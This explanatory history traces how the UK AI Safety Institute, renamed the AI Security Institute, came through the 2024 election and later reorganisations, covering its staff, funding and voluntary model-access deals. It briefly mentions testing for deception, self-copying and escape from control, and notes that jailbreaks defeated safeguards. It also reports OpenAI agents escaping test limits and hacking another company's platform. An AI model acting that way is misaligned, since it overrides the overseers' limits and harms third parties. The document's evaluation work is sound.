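# How the UK AI Safety Institute came through the 2024 change of government and its 2025 renaming

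## The Institute and how a British government changes hands

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. It tests the most advanced AI models, studies their risks and ways to reduce them, and advises ministers. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. Labour kept the Institute after winning the July 2024 general election, and in February 2025 it changed "Safety" to "Security" in the name, keeping the initials. In July 2026 a second Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department that housed the Institute and moved the Institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet.

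New governments often drop their predecessors' projects, and Sunak had made AI safety something of a personal cause, which raises the question of whether the Institute survived his departure. The answer depends on whether survival means keeping its name, its staff or its purpose, because an office can keep one and lose another.

### What the Institute does

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding document from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave the Institute three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. Evaluating a model means running structured tests of what it can do and how it behaves. Early tests would cover four areas: how much a model helps someone who wants to commit cybercrime or acquire a weapon, what harm it might do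 to society (through bias or manipulation, for example), whether its safeguards hold when skilled people attack them, and whether it could escape human control, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself.

The department (DSIT) gave two reasons for a government to do this work. It argued that most such testing took place inside the companies that build the models, to no common standard, and that nobody outside could verify the results. It also argued that some tests bear on national security and need very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. Hiring a private auditor would address the first concern more easily than the second.

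If a company agrees, the Institute does pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model before the public can use it. A warning at that stage can still lead the company to strengthen its safeguards or give ministers time to prepare.

The AI Security Institute lists seven research areas on its website, including cyber misuse, safeguards, and "control", or how to oversee a system that may not behave as its makers intended. It gives away some of its testing software, including a tool named Inspect, and has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. In a comparison featured on its home page, the institute tested AI models on hacking tasks. Two recent Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Ministers can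 use such figures to estimate how soon criminals will have a given capability.

The Institute gives some of its advice directly to the prime minister. On 30 November 2026 it published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by its directors de Zoete and Burnikell. The same day, Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that AI could outpace human control. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported his warning alongside the Institute's finding that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

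The Institute's power is also limited to giving advice. Its founding paper said it would not act as a regulator, be responsible for decisions to release a model, or certify a system as "safe". In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given in October 2026, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), recalled the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors because earlier laws to protect child workers had failed when nobody could enforce them. He then praised the Institute as the sort of expert body a state needs. The parallel holds for expertise but not for powers, since the 1833 law let inspectors enter mills and no British law lets the Institute enter an AI company.

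### Scarce people and borrowed models

The Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion, and more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Few people can design a convincing test of whether a model would help someone build a pathogen, and AI companies want to hire them too, so the Institute has relied in part on exceptions to the civil service's ordinary hiring rules. A new government could damage the Institute without sacking anyone, because staff with other offers might leave after a few months of doubt about its budget or purpose.

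The models belong to the companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which lend them to the Institute voluntarily before release and can decline to do so. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Anthropic did not give the Institute its Mythos 5.1 model in September 2026, when the White House wanted American officials to test new models first. Earlier that month, the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, had asked Narayan whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), followed an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked another company's platform.

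A British election does not directly affect these loans, but a decision in Washington or San Francisco can end one even when nothing has changed in London.

### Who leaves and who stays

When the governing party loses a general election, the prime minister resigns, usually the next day, and the monarch appoints the winning party's leader. The defeated party's ministers all leave office. This happened in July 2024. The prime minister can also change without an election, when the governing party picks a new leader. Burnham took office this way on 20 July 2026, after Keir Starmer resigned (AsiaOne, *Burnham becomes UK's 7th prime minister in decade after Starmer resigns*, 2026).

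The second kind of change is usually milder. The Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) shows that the home secretary and the work and pensions secretary kept their jobs under Burnham. Kanishka Narayan, the junior minister for AI since September 2025 (Hindustan Times, *Who is Kanishka Narayan?*, 2026), was promoted and became the first AI minister to attend cabinet (Stanciuc, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*, 2026). For the Institute, the 2024 election was the harder test of political support because it removed every minister who had backed the project.

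Special advisers are political appointees who give ministers the party-political help that officials may not give, and they leave when their ministers do. Under the UK government's *Code of Conduct for Special Advisers* (2024), an adviser's job ends with the administration, or when the appointing minister leaves the government or moves to another post. If there is an election, the job ends sooner, at the end of the day after polling. Britain voted on 4 July 2024, so the Conservatives' advisers had lost their jobs by the end of 5 July.

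A special adviser can be very powerful without any specific role, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank. It gives the example of Dominic Cummings, who had a wide but undefined brief as the prime minister's "chief adviser" until November 2020. But the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires special advisers' code to bar them from authorising public spending and from exercising power over the management of the civil service. When they leave, a policy may lose its best-placed supporters in government, but the budget holders and line managers remain.

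Civil servants are permanent officials and stay when the government changes. The principle goes back to the Northcote-Trevelyan report of 1854, which recommended appointment on merit instead of patronage. The Institute for Government traces how the 2010 act put the management of the civil service into law. An earlier edition of the special advisers' code, from the UK government (2015), explains that civil servants must be impartial to keep the confidence of future governments of another party. The rule also limits ministers. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The accountability of civil servants* quotes a warning that if ministers choose their own senior officials, the service may eventually lose its ability to work for successive administrations.

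The Institute's technical staff are civil servants, so the 2024 election did not by itself end their contracts. The line between official and political work is less clear at the top. Jade Leung was both the Institute's chief technology officer and Starmer's adviser on AI. She kept both jobs under Burnham until the end of September 2026, when she stepped back for personal reasons and became the Institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

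In the United States, by contrast, an incoming president fills roughly 4,000 posts with political appointees, including the heads of most agencies and often several layers of managers below them. A research office in Washington can therefore lose its leaders on inauguration day even if nobody has decided anything about the office.

### Redrawing the departments

A British prime minister can create, merge, abolish or move departments more or less at will, so officials may keep their jobs but end up in a different department. Officials in Whitehall (shorthand for central government) call such a reorganisation a machinery-of-government change. Kattel (2026), in *The Moving Ministry*, contrasts the practice with continental Europe, where the law fixes the shape of ministries and a reorganisation may take years.

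Responsibility for science policy has moved between departments especially often. Huxiu's *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the end of DSIT, traces it from the trade department in 1995 to a new innovation and universities department in 2007, the business department in 2009, a business and energy department in 2016, DSIT in 2023 and back to business in 2026. Such moves cost money and, worse, distract staff from their work. Kattel cites an Institute for Government estimate of about £15 million in direct costs for a new department or a typical merger, with the true cost probably much higher. According to Huxiu, the business and energy department took two years to work normally.

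How exposed a public body is to a change of government depends on its legal form. The Institute was a directorate of DSIT, a unit inside the department with no legal existence of its own. A minister can close a directorate without a vote in Parliament, though its staff remain civil servants with employment rights, and the department must find them other work or pay them off. Moving a directorate is just as simple. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of July 2026, covers the Institute's transfer in half a sentence. To redirect a directorate, a minister only has to issue new instructions.

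An arm's-length body works at some distance from ministers day to day, under its own chief executive and often a board. The term covers several legal forms, including executive agencies, which are still legally part of a department. A ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 6th November 2024* (2024) refers to an official list that gives each agency's parent department and responsible minister. Ministers can usually close or absorb an agency without an act of Parliament. In August 2025 they announced that they would merge the UK Space Agency, an executive agency, into DSIT. Changing an agency's direction takes more paperwork than changing a directorate's, because a published framework document sets out who decides what. A chief executive with a public profile can also object.

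A body has a statutory footing when an Act of Parliament sets out its existence, duties or powers. Many arm's-length bodies have this protection, though many others do not. To close such a body or rewrite its duties, ministers must pass another act or use a power in the original one. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science, is a useful comparison because DSIT was also its parent department. The 2022 act that created ARIA lets ministers dissolve it by regulation, but only after ten years. Statute mainly protects a body from being closed quickly and quietly. It seldom guarantees a generous budget, and the 2022 act did not stop Burnham from abolishing ARIA's parent department.

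The Institute has no such protection. But because it is a directorate, with no board to reappoint and no statute to amend, a prime minister who likes it can take it over intact.

### Six ways to measure continuity

"Survival" is too coarse a word for a body like this. Six things can each continue or stop on their own, and each leaves its own evidence:

- People: whether the same leaders and specialists are still there, and whether the Institute can replace those who go.
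- Programmes: whether particular lines of testing, research and grant-making carry on after the change.
- Money: how much ministers have allotted, and for how many years.
- Remit: which risks the Institute has instructions to study, whatever its name.
- Access to models: which companies lend which models, and whether they do so before release.
- Place in government: the parent department, the responsible minister, and the distance from the prime minister.

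The Institute's place in government can improve while its access to new models gets worse. In the summer of 2026 it moved closer to the prime minister, and within about two months it had missed a leading company's new model.

Names, departments and ministers are the easiest part to set out.

| Period | Name | Parent department | Prime minister | Responsible ministers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to September 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | DSIT | Rishi Sunak (Conservative) | Michelle Donelan; Chloe Smith during Donelan's maternity leave, until July |
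| September to November 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | DSIT | Rishi Sunak | Michelle Donelan |
| November 2023 to July 2024 | AI Safety Institute | DSIT | Rishi Sunak | Michelle Donelan |
| July 2024 to February 2025 | AI Safety Institute | DSIT | Keir Starmer (Labour) | Peter Kyle |
| February to September 2025 | AI Security Institute | DSIT | Keir Starmer | Peter Kyle |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | AI Security Institute | DSIT | Keir Starmer | Liz Kendall, with Kanishka Narayan as junior minister |
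| July to December 2026 | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | Andy Burnham (Labour) | Louise Haigh, Minister for the Cabinet Office; Kanishka Narayan, Minister for AI |

The changes came one or two at a time. The 2024 election replaced the party in power but did not change the Institute's name or parent department. The name changed seven months later, while the prime minister and secretary of state stayed the same. The prime minister and the parent department did not change together until July 2026, and the minister who knew the Institute best stayed on through that change.

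## Building the team under Rishi Sunak, April 2023 to June 2024

The organisation that Labour inherited in July 2024 was fourteen months old and had already changed its purpose once. On 24 April 2023 Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large AI systems with many uses, such as those behind ChatGPT. The government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, was mostly about economic growth. The Taskforce would build up Britain's own AI capability and spend its money on infrastructure and on AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Safety was part of the plan largely because ministers thought businesses and the public would not adopt AI they could not trust.

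Seven weeks later, in *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) presented the same £100 million as spending on AI safety and claimed that no other government was spending as much. In September ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, with "frontier" referring to the most capable models, and made assessing the dangers of those models its main job. Work on public services remained one of its tasks but became a lower priority. These changes happened under one prime minister and without an election, so the change of government did not necessarily cause a later change of direction under Labour.

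### A start-up on the department's books

In June 2023 the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. He had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written the annual State of AI report since 2018. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he answered directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. He also agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, had advised the two ministers on setting up the Taskforce until Hogarth arrived.

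The model was the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. Ministers promised Hogarth "the same agility and delegated authority", which suggests he would be able to commit money without waiting for the department. He got a more ordinary arrangement. In its first progress report, that September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself a "start-up inside government" but added that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government".

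Those rules covered most of what an ordinary start-up decides for itself. The Taskforce was part of DSIT, and the department's permanent secretary (its most senior civil servant) was the accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for how the money is spent. The Treasury applied its usual spending controls. Staff had to follow the usual rules on conflicts of interest and on jobs taken after leaving. Ministers told Parliament in the *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that the researchers would work alongside a team of civil servants, under a senior official who reported to the permanent secretary.

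"Start-up" described how the Taskforce worked more than any legal freedom it had. Hogarth published progress reports like a founder writing to investors, gave the Taskforce's age in weeks, and held himself to one measure, the research team's combined years of experience. He also had direct access to Downing Street. Sunak released Oliver Ilott, the official who ran his domestic private office, to be the Taskforce's director. Sunak's AI advisers also took a close interest. One of them, Henry de Zoete, returned years later as one of the Institute's directors.

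Sunak's attention probably did more than any formal power to help the Taskforce move quickly, and that attention would end when he left office. But the budget was in DSIT's accounts and Ilott was a civil servant, so both could stay after Sunak left.

### Advisers, partners and computers

The Taskforce's first advisory board had seven members. Two were AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and Paul Christiano, who had led a team at OpenAI working on how to make language models do what people intend. Three came from national security: the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency; a deputy national security adviser; and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. The other two were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor and a leader of the medical profession, and Clifford, the vice-chair. The board was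 in place 17 months before "Security" entered the Institute's name, so the connection with the intelligence agencies predates the Labour government.

Because the Taskforce had so few researchers of its own, it brought in much of its expertise from outside. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems for the ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help, and did similar work for the British government. Trail of Bits, a security firm, worked on hacking risks. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project came on secondment to design tests of AI's effects on society. By the end of October the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations, including Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people using them.

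The Taskforce got results quickly but sacrificed some depth. Its first deadline was the AI Safety Summit, which Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its researchers gave ten-minute demonstrations there on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. A week later, Clifford and Emran Mian, the DSIT official in charge of digital technology, answered questions from MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Clifford described a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested the user was working class. Mian defended the use of partners ("We were not trying to do it all in-house") and conceded that much of the work had not yet been peer reviewed.

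The Taskforce was also short of computing power. Some safety research needs a lot of it, especially interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a model. The data science team at 10 Downing Street helped the Taskforce get started. For the longer term, the Taskforce supported DSIT and the University of Bristol in launching Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of specialised chips, but it was not yet available in the autumn of 2023. The Institute was later promised priority access to the national computing programme that includes Isambard-AI.

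### The first handover

On 2 November 2023 the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Nearly all of the Institute came from the Taskforce, though the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called it "a new institution established for the long-term" in the founding paper. The research team became the Institute's "initial core", Hogarth stayed as chair, and the advisory board stayed too. The Institute took over the Taskforce's safety research and model testing, and remained in the same department under the same secretary of state.

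*Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that two of the taskforce's jobs did not move to the institute. Finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities went to DSIT's policy teams instead. These jobs had filled most of the April press release. Within about six months, the government had reduced a body meant chiefly to promote AI to the part that studied its dangers.

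That narrowing probably made the Institute easier to inherit. Any new government would have its own plans for growth and the health service, and so good reason to reconsider a taskforce that bought AI for hospitals. A laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities conflicts with far fewer manifesto promises. The handover was much easier than a change of government, however, because the same people stayed in charge.

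The government also planned to recruit a chief executive. Hogarth's next two progress reports named new research directors and a chief technology officer, but no chief executive.

In the founding paper, the government promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding "as an annual amount for the rest of this decade", but "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement for that level of public funds". Ministers presented the promise as proof that the Institute was permanent, and Mian told MPs that the aim was "to create certainty about its funding".

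The founding paper does not give the annual amount in pounds. According to Mian, the original £100 million covered the financial years 2023–24 and 2024–25. An even split would be £50 million a year, but the pledge referred only to the second year, whose share may have been different.

The condition made it easy for a later Treasury to drop the pledge, since someone other than the Institute would judge whether it still needed the money. Even an unconditional pledge could not have bound the next government. Departments had budgets only up to the spring of 2025, and a party that won an election before then could set its own. Still, the pledge gave the Institute a public funding figure to cite when arguing for money, and it offered some reassurance to researchers deciding whether to leave well-paid jobs.

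### From one researcher to more than thirty

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of it and had paused his PhD to join in April. The four progress reports cover the period after Hogarth's arrival.

| Date | Researchers | Combined years of frontier AI experience |
|---|---|---|
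| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | No headcount published | More than 50 |
| October 2023 | "Tripled" since September; no headcount published | 150 |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 |
| May 2024 | More than 30 | No figure published |

Years of experience is a flattering measure for a young team, because a single senior hire can add a decade. It is also a poor guide to how long people will stay. Several of the people who raised the early figures still had another job to go back to. Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept his post as an associate professor at Oxford, and David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, came to help plan the research programme before the summit.

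Some of them soon left. Hogarth (2024) announced in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, that Krueger was returning to academic work and advocacy after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI whose appointment Hogarth had announced in October, was also stepping away, partly to concentrate on other projects. The team's combined experience rose by only 18 years between November and January, after rising by about 100 in the seven weeks before the summit. Hogarth described the winter as a time to "consolidate" around the core research, which seems fair, since building a laboratory is harder than recruiting well-known people before a summit.

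The next hires mattered more in the long run. Jade Leung had joined in October 2023 from OpenAI, where she led work on governing very advanced AI, and was chief technology officer by May 2024. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind, where he had run the team working on how to keep control of systems more capable than people. He was best known for "debate", a proposed method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can spot the flaws in what they say. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, took charge of research on AI's effects on society.

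Irving's arrival strengthened the team and showed other researchers that someone of his standing would join. Hogarth recalled a potential recruit telling him in July 2023 that the Taskforce might get some good people, but perhaps never "someone like Geoffrey Irving". The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) had admitted in its second report that it could not match the companies' pay and had to compete "on mission". Once a few respected people have accepted lower pay for the mission, others find it easier to do the same, but if those people leave, others may follow.

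In February 2024 Hogarth aimed to have 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year. The Institute was a little over halfway there when the election came, so the rest of the hiring depended on the next government.

### What was running by the election

The Institute's main work was testing models. By February 2024 it was working on the four areas named in its founding paper. In one of these, misuse, it had narrowed its focus to chemical and biological weapons and hacking. According to the AI Safety Institute (2024), 22 partner organisations were helping with this and related work.

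In May the AI Safety Institute published its first results, from tests in April on publicly available models. Hogarth summarised them in the Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Some models could supply knowledge that was useful for harm as well as for good, but they struggled in other areas. Even basic "jailbreaks", prompts worded to get round a model's refusals, defeated the safeguards. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* noted that the Institute would not say publicly which companies' models it had tested. That made its results hard for outsiders to use, though it may have made the companies more willing to cooperate.

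The same month, the Institute released Inspect, its free testing tool. Hogarth wrote that he was unsure how common it was for governments to give away software. He hoped that a shared tool would make it easier for universities, companies and other governments to work together. The release also gave the Institute users outside Whitehall, who could keep their copies of Inspect even if a minister closed the Institute and its staff stopped maintaining the tool.

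The international scientific report had even more outside support. The governments at Bletchley had agreed to commission a review of the evidence on advanced AI, loosely modelled on the climate reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Bengio chaired it, 30 countries took part along with the European Union and the United Nations, and the Institute provided the secretariat. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the final version was due before a summit in France. The report summarised research and made no policy recommendations, so a new British government could continue it without endorsing anything Sunak had said about AI. A government that abandoned it would have had to explain the decision to the other participants.

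Other projects were at an earlier stage and would have been the easiest for a new minister to cancel, since few people yet depended on them. Donelan had signed an agreement with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, in April to work together on testing, and another with Canada followed in May. The Institute had announced an office in San Francisco, where it would hire staff and work closely with its American counterpart, but had not yet advertised the jobs. It was also starting a grants programme, worth £8.5 million according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, for research on how society can withstand the effects of AI.

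### What the companies promised

The government could do almost everything on that list on its own, but it needed a company's agreement to test a model before release. Ministers and companies described that agreement in different terms.

Sunak announced the first promise in his London Tech Week speech on 12 June 2023, saying that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". With that wording, a company could arguably keep the promise without giving access to a model before its public release, since "priority access" could mean no more than good service on a model already on sale. Sunak gave no date, did not say how complete the access would be, and mentioned no penalty for failing to provide it. A week later The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023)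 observed that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

The government's wording became stronger over time. In September the Taskforce wrote that the companies had committed to "deep model access". By the end of October its wording was "early and deeper access", although it also reported that it was still working with the companies to secure that access.

The Bletchley summit produced a longer text with more signatories, but not a firmer promise. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the official statement of what the session had agreed, governments and companies "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. They acknowledged that tests for dangerous capabilities "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed", and expressed a "shared ambition" to put this into practice. No company undertakes in the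 statement to hand over a particular model, or to wait for the results before releasing it.

In a passage of the statement that received little attention at the time, governments recognised a growing role in seeing that outside testing takes place for "frontier AI models developed within their countries". OpenAI and Anthropic develop their models in the United States, so this wording gave the US government the stronger claim to test American models. The statement preserved other governments' right to protect their citizens from models used on their territory.

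Ministers made bolder claims. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak called the outcome a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release, and welcomed the companies' willingness to deepen Britain's "privileged access". In its summary of the summit, the UK government reported that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing". The companies' remarks were warm and vague. In *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), the UK government quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as looking forward to "partnering closely" with the Institute.

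Clifford, who had helped to negotiate the deal, told MPs more bluntly the following week that it did not bind the companies: "in theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow". He believed they had entered into it in good faith, but explained why they might find it hard to keep. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, at a time when it had no serious rival. By late 2023 it had several, and each month of testing delayed sales of a new model.

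According to the best account of "access" in practice, which comes from the same session, the Institute wanted to use each model in the form the public would have. It was not asking for the weights, the numbers that make up the model. It also wanted "logging-free" access, so that its questions would not end up in a later version. This was important for national security tests, where the questions can be sensitive. The contracts with the three leading companies were complicated because they dealt with trade secrets and security on both sides, and the parties were still negotiating them in November 2023.

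The founding paper confirms that the Institute's access to the companies' models was not yet settled. The companies had made their June promise to the Taskforce, and DSIT wrote only that it "will seek" the same access for the Institute. Even in this easy handover, ministers could move the people, the budget and the chair by their own decision but had to ask the companies for access to the models.

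At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). These were more specific than anything agreed at Bletchley, but mainly covered the companies' own conduct. Each company would publish a safety framework and set the level of risk it considered intolerable, with advice from "home governments as appropriate". If it could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", a commitment the UK government highlighted in its press release.

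The Seoul text is weaker on outside testing. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the clause in which companies agree to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing risk. A company could honour that clause by explaining that no government takes part. Under another clause, companies agree to give "their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate" any details that are too sensitive to publish. The signatories included firms from the United States, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates, so for most of them the home government was not Britain's.

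### The dispute of spring 2024

The first signs of strain came from the companies. In February 2024, *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) relayed a Financial Times report that they wanted the Institute to test faster, and wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if it found a fault. These questions were reasonable because, although the Institute had no power to stop a release, a company that released a model against a government laboratory's warning would be in a difficult position.

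That same week Hogarth reported that testing before release had begun. In April Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons science committee, asked Donelan whether the Institute had received the new models "as was agreed at Bletchley Park", and whether companies had changed them at its request. She replied that the Institute was testing models both before and after release, but that their identities were "highly commercially sensitive information" (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2024). Where it found risks, she said, "we expect relevant action to be taken". She did not say whether any company had refused or made a change.

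Politico then reported that the Institute had been unable to get access to some companies' unreleased models. *Safety first?* (2024), published on 17 May by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, said that three of the four major developers had failed to provide access and concluded that voluntary agreements were "fraying". It also complained that even when companies did give access, testers could usually only send prompts to a model and read its answers, and could not see the data behind it. A company might also alter a model after the tests, so that the public received a different version from the one tested. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted Parliament to give the AI Safety Institute a legal right to see models and the power to block dangerous ones.

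Hogarth gave the official reply a few days later in his fourth progress report. He wrote of "real engagement from the leading companies" on testing before release and promised more detail later. His only example was a frontier model that the Institute had tested before its release, which the chancellor had already mentioned in the Budget. Hogarth named neither the model nor the company.

The two accounts can be reconciled, because Hogarth claimed only one model, and one of the four big developers had not held back even if the other three had. The critics' evidence was also thin, since the Ada Lovelace Institute took its figure from recent press reports rather than its own findings. This leaves considerable room for disagreement about what counts as a refusal. A company that was still negotiating a contract, or was unwilling to delay a launch for tests with no fixed end date, could correctly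 say that it had broken no promise under the wording of the Bletchley statement.

Later evidence favours the Institute but does not settle the point. In November 2024 its two leaders, Ilott and Leung, reported in *Our First Year* that it had tested 16 models, and they listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it. The 16 include models that were already public, and Ilott and Leung did not say how many the Institute had seen before release, or how many of those it had seen before the election.

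In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published on 28 May, Clark's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government to list the models the Institute had tested before release, say what changes had followed, and name any developer that had refused. The committee regarded a refusal as a breach of the "reported agreement" at Bletchley, meaning the agreement as ministers had described it, which differed slightly from the official statement. Computer Weekly put similar questions to DSIT and received no reply.

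The MPs supported the Institute itself. Research Professional News highlighted their praise for its "impressive and growing" team and their advice that the next government keep helping it recruit. The committee included both Labour and Conservative members, so the Institute had some cross-party support before the election. Sunak had called the election six days before the report came out, and the question of which companies had refused fell to the next government.

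## Labour takes over, July 2024 to January 2025

Labour took office on 5 July 2024 having promised to keep the Institute. That morning Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted that Peter Kyle, the incoming technology secretary, wanted to establish the Institute in law and pass a law on the most powerful models. The Institute was therefore unlikely to be abolished, but it was more likely to be neglected, because the prime minister who had championed it was gone, the Treasury wanted savings, and Kyle had other plans for his department.

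Kyle began by moving three digital teams into DSIT, mostly from the Cabinet Office. The department had mainly funded research, and he wanted it to run online services for the whole country as well. He first appeared before a parliamentary committee as secretary of state on 5 November, at the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee (*Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology (non-inquiry session)*, 2024). His opening statement covered economic growth, the health service, data centres and a government chatbot, but not the Institute. The omission may not have harmed the Institute, because a minister busy with a large reorganisation has little reason to interfere with a laboratory that seems to be working.

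### Who left and who stayed

According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025), Donelan and her four junior ministers left on 5 July. Kyle arrived the same day, and Feryal Clark became the minister responsible for AI on 9 July. Three of the department's non-executive directors (outsiders who advise its board), including the most senior of them, left on 1 August.

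Much less changed among the people who ran the Institute. The departures were among those who had connected it to ministers.

| Person | Role before the election | Kind of post | After the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the Institute | Named by ministers | Still chair in August 2024 |
| Oliver Ilott | Director | Civil servant | Stayed until his promotion within DSIT in 2025 |
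| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Civil servant | Still in post in August 2025 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director | Technical staff | Stayed, later as chief scientist |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | Technical staff, with an Oxford post | Probably stayed |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director | Technical staff, with an Oxford post | No reported departure |
| Sarah Munby | DSIT's permanent secretary | Civil servant | Stayed |
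| Henry de Zoete | Prime minister's AI adviser | Civil servant | Left in July 2024 |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Adviser to the technology secretary | Civil servant | Left by early August 2024 |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board | Outside expert | Labour gave him a new job in July 2024 |

The evidence is best for the director, Ilott, and the chief technology officer, Leung. Both signed the Institute's review of its first year in November 2024, with the same titles they had held before the election. Leung was still chief technology officer in August 2025, when Starmer also made her his AI adviser, according to the government's announcement, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. Ilott left to become interim director general for AI, a more senior job in the same department, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.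 Both careers advanced under Labour, which suggests that the new ministers did not see either of them as a Sunak loyalist.

At least one less prominent manager, Nate Burnikell, also stayed. He had been the Taskforce's head of safety before the Bletchley summit. His official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, lists several leadership posts at the Institute since then, including one running its technical research and testing teams.

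The evidence that the research directors stayed is more mixed. *Geoffrey Irving*, a profile on the website of the AI safety non-profit LawZero, lists him as chief scientist of the "AI Security Institute". That name did not exist until February 2025, so Irving was still there at least seven months after the election. The AI Security Institute's *Yarin Gal* also lists Gal as a research director under the new name, but this is slightly weaker evidence, because renaming a website changes the heading on old pages too. Nobody reported that Summerfield had left, but an academic can give up a part-time government role without any announcement.

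For most of the 30 or so researchers under them, too, the only evidence that they stayed is that no departures made the news. A wave of resignations would probably have been reported, since Rajkumar's departure alone was. A handful might not have been, especially as the institute was hiring and could replace leavers without its headcount falling.

As permanent secretary, Munby answered to Parliament for the Institute's spending. She sat beside Kyle when he gave evidence to MPs in December 2024, and she signed the department's accounts the following June. Emran Mian also stayed. He had defended the Taskforce's record to MPs in November 2023 and appeared with Kyle before the Lords a year later, when Kyle praised him for changing the department's culture. The new ministers could therefore ask officials who had been there almost from the beginning what the Institute did and what it cost.

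### The advisers who went

De Zoete had the most obvious political past of anyone in the table. He had been a special adviser to the Conservative minister Michael Gove and digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. But his job as Sunak's AI adviser was a civil service post, according to *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026). The rule that ends special advisers' contracts after an election therefore did not apply to him. He still left, in July 2024 according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*.

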